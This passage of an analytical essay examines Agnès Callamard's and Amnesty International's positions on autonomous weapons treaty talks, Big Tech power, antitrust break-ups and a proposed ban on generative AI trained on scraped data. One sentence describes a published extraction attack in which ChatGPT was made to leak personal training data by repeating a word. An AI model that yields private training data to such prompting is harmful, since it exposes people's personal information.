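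This goes further than Callamard's 2023 statement, which asked for law that would preserve meaningful human control. The signatories say such control is not possible with these technologies in their current form, and they explicitly reject the idea that having a person approve the system's output (a "human in the loop") solves the problem. Their demand also covers decision-support systems.

The evidence does not fully support the demand for a complete halt. The signatories acknowledge that much about AI's role in Iran is unclear, yet they conclude that AI is making warfare more violent and destructive. Showing this would require comparing AI-assisted strikes with similar strikes planned without AI, and no such comparison is public. A complete halt would also stop armies from using AI to find out that a building on a target list is now a school. The signatories' request that states disclose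 how they use AI in hostilities is better supported, because neither side can prove its case without that information.

### The treaty talks

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the target for action on autonomous weapons. CIVICUS describes it as the deadline for concluding a treaty, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes it as a deadline for launching negotiations. States missed the target under either description.

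The decisive meeting was the CCW's seventh review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules and finishing within a year. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. Amnesty again supported a treaty, this time through a programme director quoted in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026).

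Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates held informal talks instead. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

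At 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision does not require the instrument to be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

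The result supports Callamard's doubts about the CCW, because the consensus rule again let a few military powers control the outcome. Her preferred route has not produced a treaty either. More than three years after Costa Rica, the states that want binding rules were back at the CCW asking for them, and several softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

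It is uncertain how far autonomous weapons have spread in the meantime. According to PBS, the UN and the Red Cross warned in August 2026 that machines were close to targeting people autonomously, but they had not confirmed such use in battle. Activists say that drones that can strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, and Brazil's delegate told the Geneva conference that autonomous weapons were "already in use".

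## The power of technology companies and generative AI

Callamard blames much of the harm she sees in AI on a few very large companies and the governments that fail to control them. She made this case most fully in April 2024. Since then she has said less about AI itself and more about the companies' owners and their ties to Donald Trump.

### Her statements from 2024 to 2026

In the press release for Amnesty International's April 2024 annual report, Callamard warned about facial recognition, spyware and generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video after training on large amounts of existing material. She saw a "vast chasm" between the risks of new technology and people's protection against them, and she asked governments to regulate AI and rein in Big Tech.

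Most of the evidence in that release concerned technology other than generative AI. Several states were using facial recognition on protesters. Serbia had partly automated its welfare system, and thousands of people, particularly Roma and people with disabilities, lost support. Facebook's algorithms had contributed to ethnic violence in Ethiopia. These cases show that poorly regulated software can do serious harm, but Callamard's warning about generative AI was mainly a forecast.

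Callamard opened her January 2025 statement before Davos with AI. She acknowledged the "promise of the digital age" but saw no guarantee that everyone would benefit. She asked for "ironclad human rights protections" in the development process, so companies would have to consider rights while still designing a product.

By April 2025, Callamard's attention had moved to Trump. Amnesty International's press release that year had one sentence on AI, which was not a quote from her. She criticised Trump for seating "tech billionaires in prime position at his inauguration" and predicted that he would let his corporate allies "run amok", a phrase she had used about technology companies three months earlier.

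In her January 2026 Davos statement, published by Amnesty International, she called for "robust regulation to protect us against harmful new technologies" in a list that also covered the UN Security Council, climate and tax. AI appeared by name only among the topics she was available to discuss. In the April 2026 press release from Amnesty International (2026), her closest reference to AI was "technological hegemony", which she listed with military force and trade domination as part of the world order that "bullies and predators" want.

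This does not necessarily mean she cares less about AI, since by 2026 her statements also had to cover several wars and Amnesty's researchers were giving AI its own section. The unsigned global analysis in Amnesty International's *Annual Report* (2026) calls for binding, enforceable regulation and a ban on AI systems incompatible with human rights law.

### Her case for binding regulation

Callamard's argument starts with social media companies' reliance on advertising, which earns them more money the longer people stay on their platforms. Hateful or frightening posts often hold people's attention, so software designed to maximise "engagement" shows them to more people. In 2024 she called the result "an endless and dangerous feedback loop".

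She returned to this on 19 January 2026 at the Open Forum, a public panel in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Open Forum* (2026), she said "the entire business model of the big tech companies" had to be challenged. Removing individual posts would not be enough, because the companies would still profit from promoting the next one.

Amnesty International cites the 2024 UK riots as an example. After an attack in Southport killed three children, false claims that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker spread on X, and mobs targeted mosques and refugee shelters. Amnesty analysed X's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see. The case shows how dangerous amplification can be, but it is hard to know how many people would have rioted if X had shown posts in chronological order.

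Callamard also argues that technology companies use their large profits to lobby for weak rules, which in turn protect those profits. At the Open Forum she accused Trump of waging "a war" on the regulation of social media and AI to build a "techno state". If companies profit from the harm and can influence the rules, she has good reason not to rely on their promises.

Some evidence suggests that lobbying weakens regulation. In November 2025 the European Parliament voted to severely limit a law on companies' human rights and environmental duties, after lobbying by multinational corporations and by the United States and other governments. The EU also moved to simplify its technology rules, including the AI Act. But legislators may have been worried about European competitiveness anyway, so the timing does not show how much the lobbying mattered.

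Her argument fits generative AI less well than social media. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions does not need to keep people scrolling past advertisements, although it still wants them to come back. Callamard tends to treat the two industries as one. At the Open Forum she described the AI Act as Europe's attempt to tackle the social media business model and said the EU had adopted it "last year". The EU adopted the act in 2024. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, deals more directly with how platforms recommend content.

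She is more specific about remedies for social media and the press. In her interview with Fondation Hirondelle, she asked states to require transparent algorithms, so that outsiders could check whether a platform favours incitement to hatred. She also wanted to prohibit a few people or companies from owning much of the media, and to protect local and community outlets. At Davos, she also proposed teaching people how to judge what they read online.

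She also wanted Big Tech's algorithms to promote reliable information more, which is hard to reconcile with her view that governments should not certify which information is reliable. Someone would have to decide what qualifies. If governments decided, they would have the power she wants to deny them, and if the companies decided, they would gain even more influence over what people read. Her demand for transparency avoids this problem, because a regulator can check whether an algorithm promotes unlawful incitement without ruling on the truth of every post.

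### The 2024 election warning

India, the United States and many other countries held elections in 2024. Callamard warned in April that new tools could generate fake images, audio and video "in seconds" and target particular groups of voters at scale, while electoral regulation had yet to catch up.

She was right about what the tools could do. That January, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice had urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary, which Biden still won. A fake can change an election's result only if enough people encounter it, believe it and act differently, and Callamard did not say how likely this was. Her warning is therefore a reasonable argument for preparing electoral law, but it is too vague to be judged right or wrong as a prediction about results.

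Chatbots can also mislead voters when nobody is trying to deceive them. Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), the same briefing as *Unlawful by design*, reports that the Dutch data protection authority found that ChatGPT and other chatbots gave distorted voting advice. The chatbots underrepresented centrist parties and steered users towards the far right or the green-labour alliance. The finding does not show how many people followed the advice.

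### Breaking up Big Tech

On 17 April 2025, Callamard responded to a US court ruling that Google's online advertising monopoly was illegal. In a statement reposted in Radio Free's *USA* (2025), she said "a rights respecting break-up" could be an important first step.

Four months later, Amnesty International's *Breaking Up with Big Tech* (2025) made a broader case, covering Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Amnesty acknowledges that some of their dominant positions are legal, but argues that their combined power threatens privacy, access to information and other rights. Its spokesperson for the briefing was Hannah Storey, a policy adviser, who called the companies "digital landlords" in Maktoob Media's *Amnesty urges governments to break up with "Big Tech"*.

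The argument about Google and Meta centres on the data they collect about people. Advertising brought in 75% of Google's revenue in 2024 and almost 98% of Meta's. The more a company knows about people, the better it can target advertisements, and the more money it has to expand and collect more data. Google also gained access to health data when it acquired Fitbit, which makes fitness trackers, and Meta took over two potential rivals and their users when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. People who dislike a platform may stay because their friends are on it.

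Facebook told Amnesty in 2019 that it did not collect data as an end in itself and that advertising supported its business. This does little to answer the argument, because advertising makes the data valuable.

Amnesty wants states to investigate anti-competitive behaviour and break up companies where necessary. It also wants people to be able to move their data to another service and communicate with people on other services, as users of different email providers can. Dublin People (2025) adds that governments should block mergers that would deepen corporate control and monitor AI before the same companies dominate it. Meta and Microsoft replied to Amnesty in writing before publication, while Google, Amazon and Apple did not.

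AI developers need huge amounts of computing power, and many rent it. Microsoft, Amazon and Google control 60% of the global cloud market, according to an Amnesty figure reported by Common Dreams. Even a successful independent developer may therefore depend on one of them.

American technology companies' lead in AI may not be secure. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheaper model in January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value as investors wondered whether American companies would keep their advantage. DeepSeek's model censors political topics such as the Tiananmen crackdown, so more competition would not automatically protect rights.

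A break-up would reduce the companies' power, but it might leave their incentives unchanged. Five small social networks funded by advertising would still compete for people's attention, perhaps more fiercely than one large one. Amnesty International recognises this problem. In September 2025, in a separate case about search, Judge Amit Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system but ordered it to share search data with competitors. Amnesty then warned against "a reshuffling of the same harmful practices". The order shows that competition and privacy can conflict, because sharing search data may help rivals while giving more companies information about people's searches.

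### The legal argument against web scraping

*Unlawful by design*, published on 28 May 2026, is about how companies obtain the data to train generative AI. One method is web scraping, which means using software to copy material from websites. OpenAI reportedly built GPT-3, the model behind the first public version of ChatGPT, with data from Common Crawl, an archive that then covered at least 60 million internet domains. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney relied on a database with links to at least 2.3 billion images.

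Amnesty International bases its legal argument on Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. UN human rights bodies have said that information can remain protected after someone shares it publicly. Someone who posts a family photograph for friends may not have agreed to let a company use it to build an image generator.

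Amnesty argues that mass scraping fails the test of necessity and proportionality because it takes personal data indiscriminately, without people's knowledge or consent. It compares scraping to facial recognition, which also relies on huge databases of images that companies collected without asking.

The comparison is only partly convincing. Police use facial recognition to identify a particular person, whereas developers usually want language models to learn general patterns from text. But models can also memorise personal details. In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal sensitive personal data from its training material by telling it to repeat the word "poem" over and over.

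The title also makes a stronger claim than some of the briefing's legal analysis. The briefing says only that some tools "risk violating" privacy laws, and that whether they do may depend on consent, legitimate interest, security and whether people can exercise their data rights. Elsewhere it says scraping should count as unlawful where a company hides the origin of its data and has no process for excluding personal information. These conditions would make many current practices unlawful, but not every use of scraped text.

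Amnesty International's briefing proposes a ban on standalone generative AI built on mass scraping "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". Its launch statement leaves out that qualification and defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection of training data through the web. A company that carefully removed personal data might therefore avoid the ban under the briefing's wording but not under the launch statement's.

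The briefing's conclusion also calls for a ban on standalone systems that have shown patterns of discrimination. One example is an Australian study in which OpenAI's image generator DALL-E depicted almost 70% of pharmacists as men and none with dark skin, although 64% of Australian pharmacists are women. This is a real fault, but banning every model with such a pattern would leave few general-purpose models. Amnesty also asks companies to identify and remove biases and withdraw a model only if they cannot, which is more practical.

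"Standalone" products include chatbots and image generators but not a word processor with an AI writing feature. A state could therefore ban a chatbot while allowing the same model inside office software. This would favour companies such as Microsoft and Google, which already sell office software, and work against Amnesty's campaign to reduce their power. Amnesty's separate demand that companies stop scraping personal data has no exemption for AI built into other software.

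### What the companies replied

OpenAI told Amnesty International that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models to refuse requests for private information. Amnesty did not verify these claims and said they did not directly affect its findings. That conclusion seems hasty, because whether a company excludes personal data is central to Amnesty's test. An independent check of OpenAI's filtering would be more useful than assurances from either organization.

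Meta said it lacked the time to answer each point and sent links to its policies and human rights reports. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, had not replied by publication.

Amnesty also asked Microsoft and Amazon about the environmental impact of data centres. Google's greenhouse gas emissions, for example, had risen 48% since 2019, which the company attributed to data centres and its supply chain. Microsoft said it was investing in carbon-free energy, and both Microsoft and Amazon aim to be "water positive" by 2030. Amazon said its data centres in Querétaro, a drought-stricken part of Mexico, would not need a continuous supply of cooling water. Amnesty objected that Amazon had said little about how much energy those data centres use.

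### Has Callamard endorsed the ban?

Callamard has made no known statement supporting a ban on generative AI built on web scraping. At the launch, Amnesty International quoted Likhita Banerji, who heads its Algorithmic Accountability Lab. Callamard's own demands for safeguards, transparent algorithms and different business models could all be met without taking chatbots off the market.

Most of Callamard's statements on technology predate the briefing, so her not mentioning the ban in them is not a sign that she disagrees with it. As head of Amnesty, she presumably accepts its position, but the ban goes much further than anything she has said about generative AI. By contrast, she had publicly supported breaking up Google before Amnesty published its general case for break-ups.

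### Would a ban do more harm than good?

The UN Secretary-General stressed in February 2026 that regulation should not impede innovation, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International raises concerns about use of unlawful data collection systems* (2026). Callamard usually answers that governments should make policy for people's benefit and not for the profit of a few. That answer does not address how much a particular rule would burden companies. Requiring them to publish their data sources would be a fairly small burden, but banning models built on scraped data would force many developers to start again.

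The largest companies could probably cope best with a ban on scraping, since they can afford to license data and already hold a lot of their own. Mark Zuckerberg has said people have publicly shared "hundreds of billions" of images on Meta's platforms. A ban could therefore strengthen Meta unless it also stopped the company from training on its users' posts without their consent.

A ban would also take away something many people value. At the Open Forum, the historian Adam Tooze said he used AI every day and saw it as "in some senses" overwhelmingly positive. Zainab Azizi, a young Afghan panellist, gave an example that matters more for human rights. The Taliban bar girls from school after the sixth grade, and volunteers use AI and other online tools to help these girls keep learning. Callamard's point that the benefits may not reach everyone is a good reason to widen access, but a ban could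 take such tools away from people who have few alternatives.

Amnesty International criticised Australia's social media ban for under-16s because it restricted young people's access to information and left the platforms' business model intact. A ban on popular chatbots would raise the same concern about access, but it would at least target how companies build their products.

Amnesty suggests small language models as an alternative. They use less data and energy, and can work well on specialised tasks. But they are often less useful for broad questions, and they can also be trained on scraped text or on the output of a larger model that was.

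Companies usually offer voluntary safeguards instead of a ban. Amnesty replies that usage policies shift responsibility to customers and that nobody outside the company can enforce them. Arjun Prakash, who runs Distyl AI, partly agreed at the Open Forum. He said that social media companies had largely escaped accountability for what they created, and that the people and institutions behind AI systems should be held accountable.

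Binding rules depend on governments willing to write and enforce them. In March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contractual limits on using its AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Callamard's description of Trump's "techno state" raises the same problem, since she is asking states to control an industry that she believes has captured the most powerful of them. Courts elsewhere can sometimes act on existing law, as in 2025, when Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case accusing Meta of promoting dangerous content during the war in Ethiopia.

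A ban would also be difficult to enforce. Anyone who has downloaded an open model such as Llama or Stable Diffusion can keep running it after the developer withdraws it. Regulators would need to know which data a company used, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's training data, so Amnesty could only infer that the model probably relied on web scraping. The law Amnesty demands, which would require companies to disclose how they collect training data, is therefore a more practical place to start, and it is closer to the transparency Callamard herself has asked for.
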